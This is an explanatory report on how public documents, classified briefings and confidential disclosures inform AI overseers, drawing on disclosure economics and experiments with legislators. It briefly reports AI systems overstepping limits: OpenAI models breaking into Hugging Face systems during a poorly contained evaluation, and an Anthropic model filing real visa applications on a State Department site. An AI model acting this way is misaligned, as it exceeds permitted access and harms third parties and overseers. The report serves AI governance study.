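# Public documents, classified briefings and confidential disclosures as ways of informing AI overseers

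## AI overseers and the ways information reaches them

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, answer to a scattered set of public bodies. Some can investigate a developer, while others can restrict its work, fund research on it or write laws about it. This report uses *overseer* for any of these bodies and for the individual legislators and officials who sit on them. Overseers learn about AI risks from public documents, from classified briefings (presentations of government secrets to people with clearance) and from confidential disclosures, in which a developer tells a government body something that the body must not publish. These channels differ in who receives the information, who can check it and what recipients may do with it, so a warning that would stop a product launch if it came through one channel can have no effect if it comes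 through another.

### Why overseers depend on developers

The US road safety agency crashes cars into walls with dummies inside, analyses the results and publishes them. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) compared this with AI testing, which works very differently. Anyone can buy a car, and anyone can probe an AI model from the outside once it is on sale, but much of what an overseer would want to know concerns models that outsiders cannot use yet, or never will.

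Developers normally train a model to refuse dangerous requests, so someone testing it before release needs a version without the refusals to find out what it could do for a person who got round them. When the company keeps the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) to itself, only the company can supply that version. NIST, the Commerce Department's standards institute, reported in May 2026 in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that developers frequently supply such versions to the US government's testers. The government's access depends on the developers' agreement.

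Companies' internal use of their models is even harder for overseers to see. A company can use a new model for its own coding and research before anyone outside has an account, and this use involves no customers who might complain.

A company cannot report an incident it has not noticed, which limits what any reporting duty can achieve. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during a security evaluation that OpenAI had not contained well enough. Matias and Zhang (2026) write in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that developers then quickly identified similar incidents at other firms, which nobody had previously discovered or disclosed.

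*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a case that came to light in October. In a test, an Anthropic model had to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications this way in May and August. The government had the applications on its own computers but learned the explanation for them from Anthropic.

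Near-misses leave even less for an outsider to find, since often the only trace will be in the company's logs. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) is voluntary guidance for developers from the standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA). It defines a control incident as one in which AI agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits their operator set. A near-miss is an occurrence that stopped short of this but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of it.

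*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom had requested, found "systemic opacity in key areas" of the industry. It listed safety practices and pre-deployment testing among the subjects on which policymakers lacked information, and recommended a "trust but verify" approach. California has since passed a reporting law, but verification still requires someone with access.

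### The main overseers and their powers

In the United States, congressional committees have the broadest powers. They can summon witnesses, subpoena documents, draft statutes and shape agency budgets, but they do not test models.

The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a small unit within NIST, examines AI models under voluntary agreements with developers. (The unit was called the AI Safety Institute until 2025 and then CAISI until 2026. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI.) According to NIST, it had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. CAISSI can press a developer to fix something but cannot block a release. ABC News reported in November that it has $10 million a year and no permanent leader, and that it has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said that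 the government had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. In October, Reuters reported a plan to move three of its senior officials to the White House, in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Members of Congress who used to read CAISSI's reports began asking in August why the reports had stopped.

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own, gained its role in AI oversight in June 2026. Under Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the NSA's director uses a classified benchmark of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. That part of the order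 does not authorise compulsory licensing. In Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*, Christopher Koopman, who runs a think tank called the Abundance Institute, complained that developers can decline the program but not the label.

The Super Intelligence Force is a White House task force that Trump announced on 4 October 2026, headed by the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The News International noted in *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) that the president had not said what powers it would have. The task force adopted its charter at a meeting in mid-October, as Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. This started a 120-day window for settling how the government should handle AI. According to Stan (2026),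 in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, the members discussed no new laws or rules at that meeting. They did warn companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", and assigned one member, the defence official Emil Michael, to build a system through which developers report incidents.

Much of the task force's leverage comes from an accord that Trump and AI company chiefs signed in September, which Trump calls "morally binding" but which has no legal force. Political Wire relayed in *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) that the task force's chairs and company leaders set deadlines under the accord on 3 December, including an end-of-month deadline for hiring external safety auditors. The government can also compel companies. The Congressional Research Service told legislators in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*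 (2026) that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities.

California law requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties in court. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act. It can demand documents and evaluate models, and the Commission can fine a developer or order it to restrict a model. The UK AI Security Institute is a research body inside the British government with about eight times CAISI's budget. It tests models with the developers' cooperation and has no regulatory power.

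Most of the people with the closest access to unreleased models have no power to stop them, and the legislators who could write binding rules see the least. The body that receives information therefore often needs to pass it to one that can act. Whether it is allowed to do so depends on the channel through which the information came.

### The three channels

| Channel | Who may receive it | Who may repeat it | What law protects it |
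|---|---|---|---|
| Public document | Anyone | Anyone, within copyright | None against repetition |
| Classified briefing | People with clearance and a need to know; members of Congress by virtue of their office | Recipients, only to others with the same access | Classification rules and criminal statutes such as the Espionage Act |
| Confidential disclosure | The government body that the developer chooses or that a statute names | The developer, freely; officials, only as the agreement or statute allows | In the US, the Trade Secrets Act, exemptions from public-records law, and any nondisclosure agreement |

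A closed briefing is a private presentation to overseers. The term describes only the setting, so the information presented may be classified, confidential or publicly available.

People confuse *classified* with *confidential* partly because "Confidential" is also the lowest of the three American levels of classification, below Secret and Top Secret. The practical difference is whose secret it is. Under Executive Order 13526, issued in 2009, officials may classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls. Nuclear weapons data are an exception, because they are secret by statute from the start, whoever works them out. A developer's own test result therefore begins as the company's property, and the company can give it to CAISI in confidence and publish it the next day. Classified information stays secret until the government releases it, and a recipient who leaks it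 may go to prison for years. A federal employee who leaks a company's trade secrets faces at most one year in prison.

Information can go from confidential to classified on its way to overseers. Under Executive Order 14409, a developer hands over its model on nondisclosure terms, and the NSA then assesses the model through a classified process. Officials share the assessment with the developer "as appropriate", so the company may never learn what the government concluded about its product. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that when the administration finished the voluntary framework for this arrangement in August, the White House would not disclose what was in it or who had seen it.

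Developers can disclose one event through several channels. In the incident guidance, NIST, NSA and CISA list "Notify Government" and "Share Information Publicly" as the ninth and tenth of ten separate practices. The guidance itself is marked TLP:CLEAR, the most open label in a scheme for marking how widely recipients may share a document.

### Five tests of an understanding that an overseer can act on

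Hearing about a risk is not enough for an overseer to act on it. An overseer has an actionable understanding of a risk when the answer to each of these five questions is yes.

1. Did the overseer learn something new? The comparison is with what a careful reader of the public documents already knows. An official who reads out a company's published risk report behind a locked door has added nothing to it.

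2. Did the account include the material facts, and the dissent? A fact is material if it could change the decision. Dissent means the views of those, inside the company or the agency, who looked at the same evidence and reached a different conclusion. Leaving it out turns a disputed judgement into a finding.

3. Could anyone check it? The checker need not be the overseer, but somebody competent other than the source must be able to look. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), objects on this ground to the NSA's benchmark, because the same director sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Its proposed remedy is to bring in federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which have secure facilities and do not live on developers' money. Cleared officials would keep the final decision, so the check would work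 without publishing the benchmark.

4. Could the overseer lawfully discuss and use it? Legislators work by persuading colleagues, consulting experts and giving reasons in public. Knowledge that they may not mention is of limited help with any of these, though it may still be enough for a pointed question in private.

5. Did it arrive before the decision? An earlier draft of Executive Order 14409 gave the government 90 days with a model. Trump rejected that draft, and the White House adviser David Sacks praised the cut to 30 days because companies could now comply without delaying releases, as Breaking Defense reported. The Congressional Research Service saw the other side of the bargain: a review may be too short to find the risk. And if the decision at issue is whether a company's own staff should use the model, 30 days before release may already be late.

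### One discovery through three channels

Suppose a developer is six weeks from releasing a model. Its testers remove the model's refusals and find that it can locate previously unknown flaws in the software that runs water-treatment plants, and can write working attacks that exploit them. The company adds a filter to block such requests. Two of the testers think a determined user would get past the filter in an afternoon. Their manager disagrees, and the company rates the remaining risk as acceptable. Meanwhile, its engineers use the model every day without the filter.

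The company could put all of this in the model's system card, the public report that accompanies a release. But attackers, customers and plaintiffs read system cards, so the card would probably contain only a sentence or two about raised cyber capability and a filter that reduces the risk, and would probably leave out the two testers. Even so, a senator's aide would learn something new, and could quote it at a hearing or call a professor about it the same day. The professor could attack the filter and, if it is weak, show that. But she could not reproduce the original finding, because she does not have the unfiltered model. The card also comes out on launch day, after the decision it ought to inform. Publishing it five weeks earlier would fix the timing, but it would also show attackers where to look before the water companies have patched anything.

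Now suppose the company instead gives CAISSI the unfiltered model and the test logs five weeks before launch. Unlike readers of a system card, CAISSI's staff can rerun the attacks themselves, and they have time to ask for a better filter. They will learn about the engineers' daily use, or about the two worried testers, only if the agreement covers such things or somebody thinks to ask. Specialists from other agencies may join the evaluation, but the information mostly goes no further. CAISSI cannot delay the launch, and unless the terms allow it, CAISSI cannot tell a committee drafting a bill on water security what it has seen. If the company launches with the old filter, the committee will have to rely on the system card.

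In the third version, the NSA runs the model through its benchmark, labels it a covered frontier model, and sends officials to brief an intelligence committee. The officials can tell members that a foreign intelligence service has been mapping the same plants, which the developer had no way of knowing and neither of the other channels could have conveyed. However, the members are hearing an agency's summary of a company's account, so any dissent that the company kept back is missing here too, and they cannot call the professor. They can question the officials in closed session, or put money for repairs into a secret part of the budget, but a member who wants a public law has to find an unclassified reason for it. The briefing may happen before the launch or well after it, depending on when the agency asks for the meeting. If nobody thinks it appropriate to share the assessment with the developer,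 the company goes on believing that its filter covers the worst of the danger.

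## How privacy changes what a developer has reason to say

The water-plant example was based on the assumption that the company would tell CAISSI things it had kept out of its system card. Economists have studied since the early 1980s whether someone in the company's position has any reason to do that, mostly using examples such as banks, unions and boxes of apples. They reach different conclusions about the effect of privacy, largely because they make different assumptions about what happens to a person who lies.

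### Talk that nobody can check

Economists call a statement *cheap talk* when the speaker loses nothing by making it, it binds nobody and it can't be verified. "We are confident in the filter" is cheap talk. So is "our engineers use the model only for routine work", if the overseer can't see the logs. A listener who can't test a statement can still consider what the speaker hopes to gain by making it.

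*Strategic Information Transmission* (Sobel and Crawford, 1982) examines how much a receiver can learn from a sender who knows the facts. The sender gives the receiver a message, and the receiver then takes an action that matters to both of them. The two want somewhat different actions, and each knows what the other wants. In equilibrium, where neither side would gain by changing its own behaviour, the sender reveals at most a range in which the truth lies.

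Suppose a model's risk is a number from 0 to 100, with every number equally likely. The regulator wants its response to match the risk, and the developer wants a response 10 points milder. If the regulator took exact numbers at face value, a developer with a risk of 60 would report 50. The regulator can work this out, so it would stop trusting exact numbers. It can still trust two vague messages, "below 70" and "above 70", and it answers each with the midpoint of its range, 35 or 85. A developer at exactly 70 would like a response of 60, which is 25 points from both, so it has no preference. Every developer below 70 prefers 35, and every developer above 70 prefers 85, because even a company that wants mild treatment does not want the government to ignore a serious danger. Both messages are therefore honest, but the regulator cannot tell a risk of 5 from a risk of 65. If the developer wanted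 a response only 5 points milder, it could credibly report one of three ranges. If it wanted a response 25 or more points milder, the regulator could learn nothing from what it said.

Privacy plays no part here, since there is only one listener.

### A second listener

*Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) models a sender with two audiences. The sender knows which of two states of the world is true. Each audience chooses between two actions and wants the one that suits the true state. The sender's payoff is the sum of what it gets from each audience's choice. It can speak to one audience privately or to both at once.

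Here the sender is a developer, and the two states are that its model is dangerous or that it is not. The two audiences are a regulator and the market (customers and investors). Both treat the model as safe until they learn otherwise, so the developer neither gains nor loses by staying silent. The table shows, for two invented cases, what the developer gains or loses when each audience comes to believe the model is dangerous.

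| Case | Is the danger real? | Regulator believes it | Market believes it | Both believe it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful help | Yes | +2 | −5 | −3 |
| Useful help | No | −1 | −5 | −6 |
| Valuable reputation | Yes | +2 | −1 | +1 |
| Valuable reputation | No | +2 | −5 | −3 |

An audience learns something from an admission of danger only if a developer with a real problem gains by making it and a developer without one would lose. In the table, this condition appears as a plus in the "yes" row and a minus in the "no" row below it.

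In the help case, the regulator can offer help, such as specialists who know how foreign hackers work, that is worth 2 to a developer in real trouble. A developer with no such problem would get only needless intrusion and lose 1. In private, then, the developer in trouble admits it, nobody else pretends, and the regulator can believe what it is told. But a developer loses 5 in the market if it is thought dangerous. In public, the developer in trouble would give up 5 to gain 2, so it keeps quiet and the regulator never learns that anyone needed help. Farrell and Gibbons call this *subversion*, meaning that one audience's presence prevents honest communication with the other. They suggest that letters of recommendation work this way, since a writer may be less frank if the subject will read the letter.

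In the reputation case, officials reward any developer they believe to be dangerous with 2, perhaps in contracts and invitations, whether or not the danger is real. Every developer therefore tells the regulator in private that its model is dangerous, and the regulator ignores them all, including any with a real danger to report. Private talk to the market is just as useless, because every developer claims to be safe. But the market punishes a false claim of danger more heavily than a true one. A company whose model really can break into water plants loses only 1, because it has a powerful product and keeps most of its customers, while a company that falsely claims this ability loses 5. If claims are public, the company with the real danger gains 1 overall and the company making the false claim loses 3, so only the first speaks up, and both audiences can believe it. Farrell and Gibbons call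 this *mutual discipline*. Their own example is a firm that wants to look rich to its bond-rating agency and poor to its union, and is believable only when both are listening.

The general condition depends on the developer's payoff from telling the truth and being believed, minus its payoff from a successful lie. With the regulator, this difference is *v₁* when the danger is real and *v₂* when it is not. With the market, the corresponding differences are *w₁* and *w₂*. The developer is honest with the regulator in private if *v₁* and *v₂* are both at least 0, and honest in public if *v₁* + *w₁* and *v₂* + *w₂* are both at least 0. In the help case, *v* is (2, 1) and *w* is (−5, 5), so the sums are −3 and 6, and the developer is honest in private but not in public. In the reputation case, *v* is (2, −2) and *w* is (−1, 5), so the sums are 1 and 3, and the developer is honest in public but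 not in private.

A developer with reason to be honest with each audience separately will therefore also be honest with both together. Publicity does damage only where the developer would have been dishonest in at least one of the private conversations. Instead of secrecy, an overseer can also offer more help. If the help were worth 6 instead of 2, a developer in trouble would come out 1 ahead by admitting it in public, and the market would learn the truth too.

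These results depend on what each audience assumes about a developer that stays silent. Suppose, in the reputation case, that security officials presume every frontier model is dangerous while investors presume none is. A silent developer then gets its payoff of 2 from the officials and loses nothing in the market. Public honesty would bring it 1 at best, so it will avoid speaking in public, even though anything it said there would be believable. Farrell and Gibbons give the similar example of a government that plans to build a highway through one of two neighbourhoods and prefers not to say which, so that people in both keep investing in their homes. They add that such a sender may still be willing to talk in private, where its statements convey no information.

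In *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, Battaglini and Makarov had volunteers play laboratory games in which a sender addressed one or two receivers. Adding the second receiver changed communication between the sender and the first. More information got through in games where the theory allows an honest equilibrium.

Confiding in the regulator also depends on the disclosure staying private. In the help case, a developer gains 2 for certain by confiding and loses 5 if the market finds out, so confiding is not worthwhile if the chance of a leak is above 40 per cent. The same calculation applies to leaks inside government. If a company believes that what it tells CAISSI's testers will reach a White House office with other interests, it is no longer speaking only to the audience it chose.

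### Statements that someone can check

If an overseer can check what a developer tells it, silence becomes informative. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains this with a seller of boxed apples. A box holds anything from 0 to 100 apples. The seller knows how many are inside and may say as little as he likes, but he may not lie. If he labels the box "at least six apples", a sensible buyer concludes it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven and charged more. If he leaves the box unlabelled, she concludes it is empty. The seller can foresee this, so he may as well state the true number.

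In *Good News and Bad News* (1981), Milgrom reached the same result for what he called games of persuasion, such as one between a regulated firm and its regulator. The decision-maker, here the regulator, adopts "extreme skepticism" and assumes that the firm would withhold information only if it were very unfavourable, so the firm's best reply is to disclose everything.

If this worked for AI, it would remove the problem in the help case. Safe developers would prove they were safe, so a dangerous developer would lose the 5 in the market whether or not it spoke. It might as well admit the danger and get the help.

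But the argument depends on several conditions. According to *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, antifraud law must be strong enough to keep sellers' statements truthful. The information must also be easy to check and explain. Grossman notes that a doctor might have to put his patient through medical school to fully describe his work on ulcers, and much AI evaluation is nearly as hard to explain to a senator. Most importantly, the buyer must know that the seller has the relevant information, such as a count of the apples.

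Outsiders can't be sure which tests a developer has run, so a developer that gets a bad result can say nothing and look like one that never ran the test. In a hypothetical group of 100 developers, 40 have a dangerous model. Fifty of the 100 run a test and learn that 30 of their models are safe and 20 are dangerous. The 30 with safe models publish their results, and the other 20 say nothing. The 50 that never ran the test are also silent, and 20 of those have dangerous models. So 40 of the 70 silent developers have a dangerous model, or 57 per cent, compared with 40 per cent of the whole group. Silence is therefore only weak evidence that a developer's model is dangerous.

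Real listeners do not always infer as much as they could from what a speaker withholds. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a simple laboratory disclosure game in which senders revealed good news and withheld bad. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what was withheld, at least without repeated feedback on their guesses. On average, senders accurately predicted how receivers would act, and they withheld more when they expected receivers to be more gullible.

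### When the overseer publishes what it finds

An overseer can also gather information from a developer in confidence and then publish it itself. The economist Edward Simpson Prescott examined this option for bank supervisors in *Should Bank Supervisors Disclose Information About Their Banks?* (2008). American supervisors examine every bank at least once a year, or every 18 months for some small ones, and score it from 1 (best) to 5 on capital, management and other measures. Publishing the scores would seem to help investors at little extra expense, since the government has already paid for the examinations.

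Prescott objects to publishing supervisory information because the supervisor gets much of it from the bank. *The Costs and Benefits of Bank Supervisory Disclosure* (Prescott and Slivinski, 2009) explains that a bank that admits a problem has to deal with the supervisor and, if the supervisor publishes, with the market's reaction as well. A healthy bank can tolerate that, but a weak one will be less willing to talk, and the supervisor most needs to know about weak banks.

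Some invented figures show the size of the effect. Suppose admitting a problem costs a bank 2, in the extra capital and attention the supervisor demands. If the bank hides the problem, examiners have a one-in-four chance of finding it, and the bank then pays the same 2 plus a fine. The fine must be at least 6 for hiding the problem to cost as much on average as admitting it, since a quarter of 8 is 2. Now suppose the supervisor publishes the problems it learns of, and any bank with a known problem loses another 5 in the market. Admitting a problem now costs 7, so the fine has to rise to 21. If the fine stays at 6, examiners must find hidden problems more than half the time.

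Prescott concludes that a supervisor who wants candour from banks must keep their scores secret and also stop the banks from publishing them, as American law does. Otherwise the banks with the best scores will publish at once, the next best will follow to avoid being taken for the worst, and so on down the line. He and Slivinski make an exception for the 2009 stress tests of the 19 largest banks, because the government ran them to reassure investors and secret results could not have done that.

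*Let the Light Shine on Bank Supervisors' Examination Ratings* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024) replies that Prescott counts the costs of publication but leaves out the benefits, such as investors putting pressure on badly run banks. It argues that if bankers lie, governments should raise the penalties and publish anyway. This is reasonable to the extent that penalties can be raised. But in *Disclosure of Stress Test Results*, Berlin (2015) doubts that a regulator who cares about the economy would ruin a bank over a misleading statement, and his model assumes limited punishment.

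Berlin also drops an assumption Prescott relied on, that investors cannot see what the supervisor does. When a supervisor orders a bank to raise capital, investors notice. In Berlin's model, the harshest penalty for a weak bank caught lying is having to raise the capital it should already have had. If inspections uncover the truth 70 per cent of the time, a weak bank that claims to be strong escapes 30 per cent of the time, so the regulator can get honest answers only by excusing 30 per cent of the banks that confess from raising capital. The excused banks carry on with too little capital, and investors, who understand the policy, charge all apparently strong banks more for funding.

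If the regulator publishes, no weak bank admits its weakness. The regulator then has to inspect every bank, and even banks where it finds nothing have to raise capital, whether they are strong or weak. Berlin finds that publishing tends to be better when inspections are inaccurate, because confidentiality then excuses too many banks. When inspections are accurate, confidentiality is better and also requires fewer inspections.

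More inspection can also backfire. *Regulating a Model* (Leitner and Yilmaz, 2017) studies banks that build several risk models and choose which to show the regulator. If the regulator monitors the bank to find the others, the bank builds fewer. Heavy monitoring is still worthwhile when the bank gains either very much or very little from the extra information, probably because monitoring then wouldn't change whether the bank builds the models.

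### Which assumptions fit AI developers

Overseers can partly check claims about a model's hacking ability, because testers with the unfiltered version can rerun the attacks. They have no similar way to check what the developer says about its plans for internal use, its confidence in a filter, or its reasons for overruling worried testers. Privacy can make the most difference to these claims, because the overseer has to rely on the developer's motives for being truthful.

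The effect of privacy on a company's candor probably depends on the kind of danger. A control failure, such as OpenAI's models breaking into Hugging Face, is embarrassing and has no commercial upside, so it resembles the help case. Companies will be franker about it in private, especially if the overseer has something useful to offer. Dangerous capability is more like the reputation case, because a model that can break software can usually repair it too, and investors like powerful models. An official who is told privately that a company's next system is frightening may be hearing a warning or a sales pitch, and has more reason to believe the claim if the company is willing to repeat it to its customers. However, a company that knows of an unpatched flaw has a good reason to keep it out of public view. Nobody has measured these incentives.

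The bank models fit less well, because a bank cannot refuse its annual examination and a developer can refuse CAISSI's. CAISSI's lack of power over releases may make companies more candid, since they have little to fear from telling it the truth. If the regulator in the help case could stop a launch, and doing so reduced the developer's payoff by 4, an admission that used to bring the developer 2 would lose it 2, and the developer would stay quiet even in private. Such powers would therefore need to come with inspections and penalties. The law supplies some of the penalties. California, for example, forbids frontier developers to make materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

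Developers may also publish what they give the government in confidence, whereas banks may not publish their scores. By Prescott's reasoning, companies with good results should then publish them, and outsiders should count silence against a company. But now that CAISSI no longer publishes, outsiders often cannot tell whether a silent company has a bad result, an unfinished test or no test at all. Berlin's result points towards publication, because AI testing is new and unreliable. However, the regulator he considers can act on whatever it finds. For an agency without that power, the case for publishing depends more on what customers, legislators and rival experts would do with the findings.

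The models also leave out future dealings. Farrell and Gibbons set aside reputation for honesty, and Grossman assumed that his seller would never deal with the buyer again because he wanted to consider the conditions least favourable to honesty. But a handful of frontier developers deal with the same few agencies month after month, and a company that misleads an agency may find it less willing to help the next time the company needs a favour. That should make private disclosures more honest than the models predict, for as long as the officials who remember past dealings stay in their jobs.

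All of these economists also treat the sender as a single actor. In the water-plant example, the manager and the two testers had different things to lose by speaking up. An overseer who hears only from the company gets the manager's version, whether the company reports publicly or privately.

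## Experiments on informing legislators and officials

The economists' models are mostly about what a sender will say, and they assume that a receiver who learns something useful will act on it. Politicians may not, since they are short of time and must also consider their parties, donors and voters. Researchers have tested the assumption by randomly choosing which politicians receive information, then comparing what the informed and uninformed ones do. The two groups otherwise differ only by chance, so a gap too large to be explained by chance must come from the information or from the attention that came with it.

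### Briefings in a state legislature

The political scientist Adam Zelizer worked for a couple of years in a Southern US state legislature, for a caucus (a group of members with a shared interest) concerned with veterans. He describes an experiment he ran there in the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*. For each of 76 members, he picked four bills at random from a list of 16 and discussed them in a one-to-one meeting. He explained what problem each bill addressed, what it would change and what it would cost, and gave the member a short written report. He told members that the caucus had not endorsed the bills.

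Members cosponsored (publicly put their names to) 13.5 per cent of the bills he had briefed them on and 8.1 per cent of the others. His 304 briefings on single bills were followed by 41 cosponsorships. At the 8.1 per cent rate, about 25 of these would have happened anyway, so the briefings added about 16.

The briefings had about the same effect on bills that reached a floor vote, which members would have heard about anyway, as on bills that died in committee. This suggests that the briefings did more than remind members that the bills existed.

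One bill contained a serious drafting error, so his briefings on it were critical. The sponsor later corrected the error and asked for support on the floor. Among members who had received no briefing on the bill, 78 per cent cosponsored it and 93 per cent voted for it. Among those who had heard the criticism, the figures were 62 and 76 per cent. Only about 20 members had heard it, so the size of the gap is very uncertain. These briefings were the closest thing in the experiment to a warning about a risk, and they seem to have reduced support even after the sponsor corrected the error. Similarly, an overseer who hears that a model is dangerous may still vote on that basis after the developer has fixed the fault.

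The briefings mainly swayed members who already tended to support the sponsor's bills and hardly affected those who had little in common with the sponsor. This comparison is less certain than the main result because Zelizer could not randomly assign members' sympathies, but it gives some reason to doubt that better information will bring opposed overseers to agree.

The briefings also affected legislators who had not received them. In *When one state legislator changes their position, expect others to follow*, Zelizer (2019) argues from this experiment and a repeat the next year that legislators influence one another. Members of this legislature share offices, and an officemate's briefing had nearly 80 per cent of the effect of a member's own. This happened only with bills that reached the floor, so members probably look to a colleague when they have to vote. If a briefing raises one member's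 support by 5 points and an officemate's by 4, forbidding the first member to repeat what was said would remove nearly half of the total effect.

Butler and Nickerson (2011), in *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?*, surveyed 10,690 New Mexico residents about the governor's spending proposals for a special session in 2008. They then sent a randomly chosen half of the state's legislators the results for their own districts. Legislators who received the results were much more likely to vote as their constituents wanted. Coppock (2014), in *Information Spillovers*, reanalysed the data and concluded that the information had also spread between like-minded legislators, doubling the total effect. He withdrew that conclusion in 2016 because a coding error had treated all legislators as equally close in ideology, and the corrected estimates were too weak to show any spread.

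### Mayors in Brazil

The strongest evidence that information changes what governments do comes from *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021), which reports two experiments covering 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. One took place at a convention for newly elected mayors. The researchers invited 881 of 1,818 mayors, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on sending taxpayers reminder letters, a cheap way to raise tax revenue. An instructor presented the results of several trials without jargon, took questions for 15 minutes and gave out a printed brief. Of the invited mayors, 37.9 per cent came.

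Surveyors telephoned the municipalities 15 to 24 months later, without knowing which mayors had been invited. About 32 per cent of municipalities in the comparison group were using reminders. Attending the session raised this share by 10.3 percentage points, with a confidence interval from roughly zero to 21 points. The average increase among all those invited, including those who did not attend, was about 4 points.

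The session also changed beliefs. In municipalities whose mayor had attended, both mayors and tax officials gave estimates of the letters' effect that were about 20 per cent closer to the figure in the presentation, although the officials had not been there. Hjort and colleagues suggest that the printed brief made the information easier to pass on.

The researchers had picked a policy that was easy to adopt. Reminder letters cost little and offend few people, and a Brazilian mayor can introduce them without persuading a legislature. The session may also have worked partly by drawing mayors' attention to tax collection. However, if it had simply made them keener to collect tax, one would also expect them to make more use of financial incentives for paying on time, and they did not.

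### Good news and uncertain results

In their other experiment, Hjort and colleagues asked 764 municipal officials to guess how much a programme for young children would improve test scores, then showed them the result of a real study. On average, officials moved about a third of the way from their guess towards the result, though about a quarter did not change their guess. They gave more weight to large studies than to small ones, but the difference was too small. A perfectly rational reader would have given one American study 38 times as much weight as a much smaller one, while the officials gave it about 5 times as much.

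Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, ran similar experiments with the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. Policymakers started out more optimistic and more certain about development programmes than researchers and aid practitioners, although they knew the programmes less well. When participants saw evaluation results, they adjusted their beliefs more to good news than to bad. They also paid little attention to confidence intervals, the ranges within which the true figures probably lie.

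Hjort and colleagues looked for the same preference for good news and did not find it, though their estimate for the large studies was imprecise. If AI overseers do have this preference, a report that a filter works will change their minds more than a report that it fails. Both teams agree that officials take too little account of how uncertain a result is. This is a particular problem for AI testing, where a confident summary may rest on a few dozen attempts.

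### The sender and the format

Unlike Zelizer's caucus, AI developers who brief Congress have something to sell, so the experiments with lobbyists bear most directly on them. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports four such experiments. The first took place in the same Southern legislature a year after the original briefings. Some members met with the caucus staffer, others met with an outside advocate who gave them the same information, and a third group had neither meeting. The advocate was a disabled veteran who had once been an intern in the legislature.

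Members cosponsored 26.7 per cent of the bills that the staffer covered, 13.5 per cent of those that the advocate covered and 16.3 per cent of those with no briefing. By chance, however, the staffer had been given two popular bills disproportionately often. Adjusting for this reduced his advantage over no briefing to 4 percentage points, which could also be due to chance. Camp and colleagues conclude that legislators are cautious about what lobbyists tell them. The results lean that way, but the gap between the staffer and the advocate is too uncertain to settle the question.

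The other three experiments were in a Northern state, where lobbyists for colleges emailed legislators information about education funding and asked them to support it on Twitter. Hardly any did, whether or not they received the information.

| Experiment | Sender | Format | Action measured | Effect, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zelizer | Caucus staffer | Private meeting and written report | Cosponsoring a bill | +5 |
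| Camp and colleagues, South | Caucus staffer | Private meeting | Cosponsoring a bill | +4.0 (could be chance) |
| Camp and colleagues, South | Outside advocate | Private meeting | Cosponsoring a bill | −1.2 (could be chance) |
| Camp and colleagues, North | College lobbyists | Email, once with a posted copy | Tweeting support | −1.4, −0.9 and 0 (could be chance) |
| Hjort and colleagues | Mayors' association and universities | Group session and printed brief | Using reminder letters | +10.3 (barely distinguishable from chance) |

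The table doesn't show that meetings work better than documents, because none of these experiments assigned some people to a meeting and others to a document with the same content. The emails also differed from the meetings in their senders and in the action they asked for. Hjort and colleagues emailed a link to their brief to invited mayors who had missed the session, and few clicked on it. This suggests that documents may fail to inform officials because they go unopened, but it doesn't show that a meeting is better for someone who would have read the report.

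The setting may matter too. Camp and colleagues recount an experiment in which lobbyists won public support from legislators by talking to their staff over dinner, while the same effort inside the capitol building failed. A dinner is more private than an office meeting, but the staff also got a free meal, so privacy may not explain the difference.

### What the treatments lacked

Zelizer's meetings had the form of a closed briefing, in which one well-informed person met one legislator and took questions. Their content was closer to that of a public document, because he took it from bills, official cost estimates and published research. Members could check it and were free to share it with their colleagues. The Brazilian mayors could likewise give the brief to the officials who would have to send the letters. Someone who receives a classified briefing can't share it with anyone who lacks the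 same access, so the experiments probably overstate what an equally good secret briefing would achieve.

On the other hand, secret information may be more important or more surprising than the details of a veterans' bill. A developer's confidential disclosure may also contain test results that no outsider could produce. The experiments can't show how much such information would add, because they used no secret information.

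The experiments also had little to do with fights over powerful interests. A part-time legislator with hardly any staff may welcome a one-page summary of a bill that nobody is lobbying on. A rule that delays a company's main product will attract lobbyists on both sides, and one briefing would probably have less effect. Members of Congress have more staff than the legislators in these experiments did, but they may be no better informed about AI.

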